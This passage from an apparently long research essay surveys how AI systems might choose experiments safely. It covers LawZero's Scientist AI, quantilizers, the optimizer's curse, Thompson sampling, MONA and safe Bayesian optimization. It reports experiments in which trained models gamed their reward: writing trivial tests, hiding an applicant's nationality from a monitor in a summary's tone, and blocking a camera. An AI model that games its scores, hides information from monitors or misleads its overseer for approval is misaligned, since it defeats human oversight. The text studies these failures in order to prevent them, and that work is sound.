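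Bengio and colleagues raise a broader version of the problem for any request for a plan of action. Sampling highly probable plans might resemble reward maximization, and a request that is hard to satisfy within the safety rules might lead the system to loopholes in them. An experiment is a plan of action, so both concerns apply.

To remedy this, they would exclude such hacking from the scope of the experiment and have the system treat its own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the experiment takes place. In that world, a plan to alter the system's code cannot affect any result, so altering the code does not raise the plan's score.

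This remedy assumes that people can say what counts as hacking, and any form of it that their description misses remains available to the system. It also assumes that the hypothetical world is consistent with what the system has learned. A conditional probability is the probability that two things are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject questions with impossible or very improbable premises. It is easy to imagine a drug trial in a world that the AI system cannot affect, but harder to imagine AI safety research there, because an experiment on whether such a system misleads its users has to include the system. Bengio and colleagues list AI safety research among the main uses of the Scientist AI.

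The predictions also have to hold when people run the experiment after reading the system's output. Suppose the doctor tells her patients that the forecast favours drug B, and hopeful patients then report feeling better than they are. The result will be less informative than the system calculated on the assumption that nobody would see the forecast.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the remedy covers only interference that involves the system's own computations. The robotic laboratories from the Parkinson's example would damage the biosphere inside the hypothetical world too, so only the guardrail could stop them. How many harmful experiments get past the guardrail depends on how often the generator proposes them. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful experiment in a hundred. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, then one proposal in 100,000 is a harmful experiment that gets through.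 If harmful experiments are so informative that they make up half of the proposals, that rises to one in 200.

### The 2026 position

LawZero's later description of the system leaves out experiments. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that informative experiments can be harmful, but say that their system performs none and doesn't seek understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. The system still has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations instead of experiments.

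Their example is a pair of theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment to tell them apart, but the Scientist AI averages over both and has no goal of resolving the uncertainty by intervening in the world. In the doctor's case, the system reports a 0.60 chance of recovery with drug B and does nothing further. The perfect trial would still be worth 0.15 to her, but she would have to notice that herself.

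*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally for the safety of the component that estimates probabilities, called the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. The central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have once people use them. This forbids reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as a less obvious kind of feedback in which developers release several saved versions of the network and keep whichever proves most accurate. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

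The fixed dataset matters here because gathering information makes later questions easier to answer. Suppose developers instead scored a predictor on its predictions next year about drug B, with a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true cure rate. If nobody runs the trial, the best it can do is give each cure rate a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If the doctor runs the perfect trial first, the penalty falls to zero. A predictor that exaggerated the trial's benefits until she ran it would score 1 bit better than an honest one that left her undecided, so training would favour exaggeration. With a fixed dataset, the records are complete before training begins, and no later trial can change the score. Exaggeration then has no benefit, and it makes the predictor less accurate because it departs from the posterior.

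This reasoning applies to one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow people to run the trial, add its result to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on that, provided that the result enters as an ordinary observation and nobody uses it to reward the predictor that suggested the trial. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the effects of the predictor's answers.

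The formal definition of consequence invariance uses a shuffle of possible futures. The shuffle, σ, exchanges futures with one another but leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

where *y* is the statement and *x* the context. Training is consequence-invariant if each update is as likely between two shuffled predictors as between the originals. The Bayesian posterior meets the condition, because the dataset lies in the past and the shuffle doesn't touch it.

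One of their examples is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published prediction influences the odds. A predictor that steered the number to +5 would have to push it up when it was below +5 and down when it was above. Swapping up and down gives a predictor that steers to −5, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer to either number. It could still steer to zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. The condition rules out only goals that some shuffle would change.

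The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use raises the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. Before training, some share of the possible predictors at each level of accuracy is dangerous. The probability is at most the largest such share multiplied by the factor by which training can increase it. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, 10,000 misjudgements each have a probability of one in 100, so if they were independent, the probability of all of them occurring together would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence. Nobody can compute the share or the factor directly, so the claim that the bound is small rests on informal argument.

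The Predictor takes no actions. A separate program, the scaffold, calls the Predictor and other tools, and decides what to release. The scaffold must select among options using explicit criteria that people have audited. The theorem does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work in July, repeats the exclusion and describes agentic extensions as current research.

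### Where the choice of experiment ends up

A disinterested predictor, which training has never rewarded for the effects of its answers, would remove one important source of danger: the incentive to mislead people. An agent that cares only about finding a cure for Parkinson's disease has a reason to understate the damage from its robotic laboratories, so that people approve the plan. The predictor has no such reason, so if it works as intended, it will give people an honest estimate of what the laboratories would do to the biosphere. In terms of Goodhart's law, this addresses the adversarial case, where something manipulates the score.

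But somebody still has to choose the experiment, and a predictor that answers questions provides all the information needed to choose it by maximization. The doctor could ask how likely drug B is to be the good one, and how likely a favourable test result is in each case. From the answers, the doctor could calculate the test's EIG and, with the cure rates, its VOI. A short program could query the predictor in the same way about a million experiments and run the one with the highest score. That program would be a hard optimizer in the sense used here, even though all its probabilities came from a predictor with no goals.

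Fornasiere and colleagues write that there is "no channel through which a user could instill" a drive to resolve uncertainty. This is plausible for the Predictor alone, but the program gives the combined system such a drive. The 2025 proposal explains that one could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. The proposal's research cycle comes close to this, since each result joins the data that inform the next experiment. It falls short of an autonomous agent mainly because people run the experiments and decide whether to continue.

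Honest answers also help only with the questions people ask. If drug B damages the kidneys, a doctor who asks only about recoveries won't find out. The guardrail could warn her only if its designers had included kidney damage in their definition of harm.

Requiring audited criteria makes the rule for selecting experiments visible, but it doesn't make the rule mild. An auditor could approve "Run the experiment with the highest EIG" because it is an explicit criterion. The examples of acceptable criteria that Bengio and colleagues give concern accuracy, calibration, consistency and safety, but not how much an experiment would reveal or what it would be worth. They leave richer forms of agency to future work.

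LawZero still doesn't seem to have filled this gap. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the explicit agency in the scaffold deserves more discussion and promises further posts on the system's other components. As of November 25, 2026, LawZero's research page listed no paper on choosing experiments, but the list is incomplete and omits the July paper. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio said that an eventual aim was to design safe agents on this foundation, so the question will probably come up again.

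A maximizing scaffold would also weaken an assumption behind the 2026 argument. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers, and remark that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They consider an imperfect definition good enough because, in their setting, it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and nothing in training pushes the Predictor to exploit its gaps. But a scaffold that searches a million experiments for the most informative one that passes the guardrail does put optimization pressure on the definition. If the definition omits some harm and the most informative experiments cause that harm, the scaffold will select them, even though the Predictor answers every question honestly.

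## The view that quantilizing or randomizing the choice is enough

A program that uses an honest predictor to score a million experiments and then runs the top-scoring one is a hard optimizer only because of its last step. On a more hopeful view, designers can change only that step and have the program pick one of the better experiments at random. The quantilizer is the most closely studied rule of this kind, and it comes with a guarantee.

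### Quantilizing a single experiment

A quantilizer can choose an experiment by drawing many candidates from the base distribution, calculating the VOI of each, and running one picked at random from the top fraction *q*. The base distribution could be, for example, a model that imitates the proposals of human scientists. A small *q* takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to score at least 1/*q* candidates, which is a million VOI calculations if *q* is one in a million.

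Suppose that one in 10,000 protocols that scientists would propose is disastrous, in a way that the VOI calculation ignores. An agent that runs a random proposal has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1% chance, even if the disastrous protocol has the highest score.

To prove this, let *p*(*a*) be the probability of experiment *a* under the base distribution, P(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is zero or more.

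P(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*) / *q*, for every *a*

Σ P(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*) *h*(*a*)

The first line holds because the quantilizer only discards options and rescales the rest. The options it keeps had a total probability of *q*, so it divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also covers the option that straddles the cutoff, which gets the leftover probability and so stays under the limit. Multiplying both sides of the first line by each option's harm and summing over the options gives the second line: the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

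The limit holds exactly even when the agent chooses from a sample of candidates. Each of the N draws is experiment *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and each draw that ranks in the top fraction *q* has a 1/(*q*N) chance of being the final pick. Summed over the N draws, the probability that the agent picks *a* is at most *p*(*a*)/*q*.

The proof doesn't use VOI, so the guarantee holds however badly the score is wrong, and it covers harms that nobody has thought of. MIRI illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is to cure cancer, and which could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness first. That plan might score very well, but a distribution of human actions gives it almost no probability, and the quantilizer can increase that probability by a factor of at most 1/*q*.

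The guarantee is relative, though. If a disaster would be a million times worse than an ordinary failed trial, a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster is already as bad in expectation as 100 failed trials, and the quantilizer could raise that to 10,000 failed trials.

The same limit applies to any group of options taken together. MIRI uses this to answer the objection that a mild agent might build a maximizer to do its work. If delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it. But delegating may not be unusual when choosing experiments. If 5% of scientists' proposals amount to "let the design software find the best experiment", a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could hand over the choice up to half the time.

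### When the rule is optimal

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any rule that keeps expected harm within 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever harm each experiment turns out to do. A rule that made any experiment more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution would fail this requirement, since all the harm might come from that experiment. Every acceptable rule therefore obeys the limit in the first line of the proof. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit because it gives the top-scoring experiment as much probability as the limit allows, then the next one, until the probability runs out.

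This argument is only about harms. Carey divides an option's true worth into the explicit score and an implicit part that the score leaves out, and asks which rule has the best guaranteed performance. The quantilizer does if the implicit part has an upper limit, so that options may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If it has a lower limit instead, either maximizing or copying the base distribution has the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only copying has any guarantee.

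To see what goes wrong without an upper limit, suppose that 1% of scientists' proposals do hidden harm of 100 units and another 1% do hidden good of 100 units. The average hidden effect of a random proposal is then zero. But if the harmful proposals are the top-scoring 1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 loses 100 units on average, because it keeps the harmful proposals and discards the beneficial ones that offset them. This could easily happen with experiments, because a VOI calculation for one doctor's decision leaves out what other researchers might do with the result, and those unplanned benefits can be large.

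Carey tested the rule on three simple control tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. In another, an agent was scored on its total points in a pinball game, but the designer didn't want it to collect them by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which imitated only the top-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizers on every task.

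Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while these had to learn from a limited number of examples. With *q* = 0.01, about four of the 380 recorded pinball games are left to learn from.

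### The optimizer's curse

Even if a score leaves nothing out, the option with the highest score is usually worse than it looks. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in part in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

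This happens with any set of unbiased estimates. The option that looks best has a true value no higher than that of the option that really is best, and an estimate no lower. So it is overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose error averages zero.

When the agent picks the experiment with the highest score, the error grows with the number of experiments it considers. If the scores are pure noise of this kind, the best of 1,000 looks about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of a million about 4.9. A random draw from the top 1% looks about 2.7 standard deviations too good in both cases. Quantilizing therefore doesn't remove the curse, and for a search of 1,000 it reduces it only slightly, but it stops the error from growing as faster computers let the agent consider more experiments.

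A decision can be sensible even when the forecast of its value is too high, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses. In the pure-noise example, every option is equally good, so picking any of them loses nothing. The curse does damage in two other situations.

One case where quantilizing isn't enough is when the agent has to decide how much to pay for an experiment. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 possible tests that would each raise the chance of recovery by 0.05, and her estimates of that benefit have a standard deviation of 0.02. The test with the highest estimate will look worth about 0.115. If it costs the equivalent of 0.08, she will run it and lose 0.03. Quantilizing with *q* = 0.01 wouldn't prevent this, because a test drawn from the top 1% would still look worth about 0.10.

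The other is when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a standard trial has a well-established VOI of 0.09, and 1,000 novel experiments are worthless but have VOI estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. About 74% of the time, at least one of the worthless experiments will look better than the standard trial, and a maximizer will run one of them. Quantilizing can help a great deal here. If novel experiments make up 1% of what scientists would propose, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks a novel experiment at most 10% of the time.

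Real differences in value between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation. Errors shared across the options also weaken the curse. If a doctor overestimates how many patients have the disease, the VOIs of all the tests rise together and the ranking stays the same.

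Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate sceptically and combining it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. In the pure-noise example, someone who knows that the options are all worth zero ignores the estimates. If the prior is correct, the curse disappears and the agent can go on maximizing. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker needs a source for these probabilities.

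Ordinary checks on a model can't replace a correct prior. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method fits a model to past data, finds the assignment the model predicts will work best, and uses a model again to estimate the improvement. This gave estimated gains of around 60%, in line with the 22–75% in published studies of the real problem.

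Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model and then optimized a decision, and found that 53 evaluated the decision in this way. Many defended the practice on the grounds that their model predicted new data accurately. A few used separate data to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues prove that neither precaution is enough, even with randomized historical data. A model can be accurate on the kinds of decisions people made in the past and still have a small bias that becomes large on the unusual decisions an optimizer prefers. An agent that calculates VOI is in a similar position, because it uses the same model to rank experiments and to predict what they will be worth.

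### Random rules that give no protection

Drawing from the top fraction is one way to randomize. Another is to choose each experiment with probability proportional to its score, and a third, common in machine learning, is to make the probability proportional to the exponential of the score. To compare them, suppose 10,000 experiments have a VOI of 0.1 and one appears to have a VOI of 10, perhaps because of an error. The base distribution makes them all equally likely, so a random pick from it is the extreme one about 0.01% of the time.

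Under the proportional rule, the extreme experiment has a weight of 10 and the others have a combined weight of 1,000, so the agent picks the extreme one about 1% of the time. Under the exponential rule, the extreme experiment has a weight of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the others have a combined weight of about 11,000, so the agent picks it about 67% of the time. The table shows what happens if the error in its score is larger.

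| Apparent VOI of the extreme experiment | Proportional to score | Proportional to exponential of score | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 67% | 1% |
| 100 | 9% | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | nearly 100% | 1% |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so once the extreme experiment is at the top, a higher score makes no difference. The other two rules limit how strongly they favor that experiment only if the scores are bounded, and with the exponential rule the limit also depends on the units. In the two-drug example, the perfect trial has a VOI of 0.15 and the assay has a VOI of zero. If VOI is measured as a chance of recovery, the exponential rule is only 1.16 times as likely to choose the trial as the assay. If it is measured in recoveries per 1,000 patients, the trial's score becomes 150 and the rule nearly maximizes VOI. Engineers control this effect by dividing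 the score by a "temperature", like the setting of that name in the Scientist AI's experiment generator.

Some random rules give even less protection. An agent could take the top-scoring experiment nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, as simple learning algorithms often do to keep exploring. If the top-scoring experiment would otherwise have had a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen, this rule makes it about 9,000 times more likely. Rewarding the agent for staying close to what people do doesn't help either if it then picks the single option with the highest combined total. Carey points out that such an agent still puts all its probability on one option, so its losses have no limit when there is a continuous range of options.

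Conversely, a rule can maximize and still limit the probability of any given experiment. Suppose an agent draws 100 experiments from the base distribution and runs the one with the highest score. The chance that a given experiment is among the 100 is at most 100 times its base probability, so the chance that the agent runs it can't be higher than that either. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has the same limit. If the agent follows the same rule with a million draws, the limit rises to a million times the base probability, which gives little protection against a disaster with a base probability of one in 10,000.

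Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is the clearest example of why randomness isn't enough. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as a small change to an ordinary maximizer. The maximizer averages over its beliefs about the world and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A Thompson sampler draws one possible state of the world at random from its beliefs, then takes the action that would be best in that state. As *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains, the agent therefore chooses each action with exactly the probability it currently assigns to that action being the best.

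The agent therefore randomizes over what it is unsure about and maximizes everything else. Suppose the doctor can adopt an enrolment protocol that raises her recorded cure rate by 0.10 without helping anyone. Half the time, she draws the belief that drug B is good, and the best action is to prescribe B under the new protocol. The other half, the best action is to prescribe A under it. She picks the drug at random but adopts the protocol every time, because the flaw is in her utility function, which Thompson sampling doesn't randomize over.

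Thompson sampling is also a poor way to choose experiments. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or accept a penalty to ask a person what they prefer. Asking is never the best action in any state of the world the agent might draw, because in that state the agent already knows the answer. A Thompson sampler therefore never asks, and in their test problem it keeps choosing among the other actions at random forever. By the same reasoning, the doctor would never run the perfect trial, since she acts as if she already knew the result.

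Jeon and Van Roy recommend information-directed sampling instead. At each step, the agent picks the action probabilities that minimize the square of the reward it expects to lose, divided by the information it expects to gain. They prove that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in simulations with 16 actions it did far better than agents that explored for a fixed period and then stopped. The method learns efficiently, but it isn't mild, because the agent never needs to randomize over more than two actions. If the base distribution contained 10,000 equally likely experiments, one of those two would become at least 5,000 times as likely as before.

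The protection against a flawed score therefore comes from limiting how much likelier any option can become than it is under a distribution people trust. Randomness is useful only for imposing that limit, and having a trustworthy distribution matters as much as the limit itself. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. If many of the possible outcomes involve gaining power over other people, a draw from the top 1% can easily be one of them. A base distribution of human proposals would help because scientists rarely propose gaining such power, though a designer would still have to build that distribution.

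### Setting the fraction by how far the score can be trusted

The guarantee doesn't determine what *q* should be. In a proposal called soft optimization, *q* depends on how reliable the score is. People first check the score against their own judgement of some ordinary options to estimate how large its errors usually are. The agent then optimizes only as hard as the score's accuracy justifies.

A simple version follows from the proof given earlier. Let *k* be the average size of the error, meaning the gap between an experiment's score and its true worth, over the base distribution. Errors in this sense are never negative, so they obey the same limit as harms, and quantilizing can raise their average to *k*/*q* at most. The true worth of the experiment that a quantilizer picks is therefore, on average, at least

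average score of the top fraction *q* − *k* / *q*

A smaller *q* raises both the first term and the amount subtracted. Suppose the scores in the table below are VOIs for the doctor's decision.

| *q* | Average score | Guaranteed worth if *k* = 0.001 | Guaranteed worth if *k* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.0199 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | −0.86 | 0.04 |

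With an average error of 0.001, the best of these settings is *q* = 0.1, and choosing *q* = 0.01 loses almost all of the gain over a random proposal. If people can reduce the average error to 0.0001, *q* = 0.01 becomes the best choice. Setting *q* too low is much more dangerous than setting it too high, because the guarantee worsens rapidly as *q* approaches zero.

The full proposal replaces the single score with a probability distribution over what people might value. It then selects the randomized rule that does best in the worst case across all sets of values consistent with the measured accuracy. The result is usually a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the options at the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too uncertain to trust. In a toy example with 40 possible policies, *q* falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as information about people's values improves.

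The weak point is measuring *k*, because rare disasters contribute a great deal to the average error but seldom show up in a sample. If one protocol in 10,000 is disastrous, a check of 1,000 ordinary protocols will find no disasters about 90% of the time. The designers might then conclude that the score is nearly perfect and choose a very small *q*. To be 95% confident that disasters are no more common than one in 10,000, they would need to examine about 30,000 protocols without finding any, and they would have to recognize a disastrous protocol when they saw one. Even then, *q* = 0.01 would allow a 1% risk of disaster in a single experiment, and a programme may involve hundreds.

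## The view that limits on actions, horizon and approval do the work instead

A quantilizer limits optimization in every choice of experiment, including choices that could do no harm. In the last table above, an agent's average score is about a third lower with *q* = 0.1 than with *q* = 0.001, even when every proposal is safe. The alternative is to restrict which experiments an agent may run, or what may count in their favour, and let it optimize fully within those limits.

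In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) lean towards this view. They don't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worth the lost performance, because both restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. They look more favourably on a limited planning horizon, where training never rewards an action for anything that happens after a set time. This also reduces performance, but only on long-range plans, and an overseer's approval may make up for some of the loss. The comparison is a forecast, since most methods of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems, and the exception they name is short-horizon training with approval.

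### Rewarding each step by approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and later rewards count towards earlier actions. Training looks for the behaviour that maximizes

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

An agent can learn to run experiments this way, because their benefit comes later, in the final decision. It can also learn to reward-hack over several steps, with an innocent-looking early action that sets up a high score for a bad reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, drop the later rewards and put an overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness in their place:

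reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training still maximizes the sum, so it optimizes the choice at each step as strongly as before, but the overseer now supplies the foresight.

Suppose an AI system chooses the doctor's experiment and earns a reward for recorded recoveries. Ordinary training favours running the perfect trial but turning away the sickest patients, because this raises the recorded cure rate. With MONA, the system's only reward for its choice of experiment is the doctor's approval. If she rates proposals by how much she expects them to help her choose a drug, each proposal's rating is its VOI. Turning away the sickest patients adds nothing to the rating, even if she doesn't suspect a trick, because she can't see how it would help her choose.

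Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained like this has an incentive to control only the present state, the present reward and the approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it would score higher if it could set that quantity directly. Since approval is one of these quantities, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. If the doctor thinks drug B has a one-in-ten chance of being the good one, the perfect trial is worth only 0.03 to her. A system that persuades her the odds are even raises the approval it receives to 0.15.

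The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. In one, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Each test case is a small experiment on whether a program works. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the reward increased with the number of tests the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. If a wrong program passes a test as easily as a right one, the test's EIG about whether the program works is zero, so the model had learned to design uninformative experiments. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The setting was somewhat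 artificial, because the model could already program well and the researchers had to prompt it to perform badly at the start.

In another environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't detect it. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the stated nationality barely affected its results. In the remaining environment, a grid, an agent could earn a double reward by blocking the camera that watched its work. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the fully myopic agent never did.

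The benefit disappears if approval depends on what happens afterward. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each case and used its score as the approval. The model in training again learned to hide the nationality, this time so that the frozen model could use it. By the same logic, a doctor who waits for the recorded cure rate before approving a trial's design again rewards selecting patients.

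The main drawback for a distant goal is that the agent learns to run only experiments whose use the overseer can foresee. After one favourable result from the 80%-accurate test, a second test is worth running only if a third may follow. A doctor who judges tests one at a time won't approve the second, so the agent never gets to the third. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Approval doesn't have to be very accurate. On the grid, agents still did well with noisy forecasts, but noisier forecasts required a longer horizon, which makes hacking more likely. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

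MONA also does not prevent harm within a single step. If the overseer treats "build the robotic laboratories" as one step and overlooks the harm to the biosphere, the plan gets a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### Experimenting only where a bound certifies safety

Safe Bayesian optimization relies on a calculation instead of an overseer's judgement. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of something that is expensive to test, such as the dose of a drug, and uses a statistical model to pick each test. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, added the requirement that every setting the agent tests must score at least a threshold *h*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings that people already know to be safe. The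 model gives a lower bound ℓ(*x*) and an upper bound for the score of each setting *x*. A new setting *x*′ counts as safe if, for some *x* already in the safe set,

ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

where *d* is the distance between the settings and *L* is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.

Suppose the score is a patient's comfort, on a scale from 0 to 100, and must stay at 50 or above. A dose of 10 mg has a lower bound of 80, and comfort can change by at most 2 points per milligram. The agent may then test any dose up to 25 mg, because comfort can't fall by more than 30 points over 15 mg. If a test at 25 mg gives a lower bound of 60, the limit moves to 30 mg.

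Within the safe set, SafeOpt picks a maximum. Among the settings that might be best and those that might enlarge the safe set, it tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds. When the noise is the same everywhere, a more uncertain setting also offers a higher EIG, so this is close to applying Lindley's rule only within the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses an explicit information criterion with the same kind of safety restriction.

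Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user sets in advance, every test SafeOpt runs is safe and the agent gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. They tried SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a poor choice of electrodes is often painful. It explored much of the safe range, while a standard algorithm without the safety constraint soon made unsafe choices. On artificial data, they also tried a variant that always tested the most promising safe setting. It sometimes got stuck because it ignored unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, where a test would have shown that better settings were also safe.

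A safety limit can keep SafeOpt from finding the best option. If comfort drops below the limit of 50 between 35 and 45 mg and the best dose is 60 mg, SafeOpt never tests the best dose, because it can't certify that any dose beyond that range is safe.

The guarantee is also only as good as its assumptions. If comfort can really fall by 4 points per milligram, the 25 mg dose that the rule certified could score as low as 20. The proof also needs limits on the noise and on the curve's "norm", a technical measure of its complexity. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the method to more kinds of noise, but the norm is harder to deal with. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of replaced the proper bounds with rules of thumb. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times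 on an artificial function:

| How the bounds were set | Runs with an unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Proper formula, norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Proper formula, correct norm | 0 |

The proper formula was supposed to allow at most about 100 unsafe runs. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the norm from practical knowledge in realistic cases, so they propose a version whose safety depends only on *L* and a limit on the noise. Someone still has to know *L* in advance, because the tests needed to estimate it could be unsafe.

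A deeper problem is deciding what to measure. SafeOpt's original version uses one score for both success and safety. Later versions, such as the method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), model the objective and each safety function separately, so a trial could pursue cures while keeping patients comfortable. The agent learns the values of these functions as it goes, but people have to choose the functions. A safety function that measures comfort gives no assurance about kidney damage, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee covers even harms that nobody has thought of.

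SafeOpt also assumes that a test leaves the world unchanged. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for robots that have to reach a goal over unknown ground and may skid on the way. In the basic version, a place counts as safe only if its danger is below a threshold, the robot can get back from it to where it started without leaving safe ground, and the robot can reach it without a skid carrying it anywhere that fails the first two conditions. The robot chooses experiments for their value to the goal and handles danger separately, through these conditions. It looks for places that might be safe and would bring it closer to the goal, then takes measurements at nearby places it has already certified as safe.

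Requiring that the agent be able to return would rule out the robotic laboratories if the model included the biosphere and the damage was irreversible. But the robot needs the probability of each skid in advance, and nobody has comparable probabilities for the biosphere. The version for continuous spaces suits most real robots better, but it no longer guarantees that the robot can return.

Shinde and colleagues also let the robot loosen its safety limit to pursue its goal. If the robot gets stuck, it can shrink its safety margin by 1% at a time, down to a preset minimum, until it finds somewhere new to go. Forty such reductions cut a margin of three standard deviations to about two. For a normally distributed error, this raises the chance of crossing the danger threshold at the edge of the safe set from about 0.1% to about 2%. The system can instead report the trade-off to a user before it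 moves and let them decide.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Limits on actions and approval requirements leave some questions permanently unanswered. An agent that won't accept this ends up worse off, according to a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment with computable probabilities, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly perfect rewards forever. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to bring about its own destruction.

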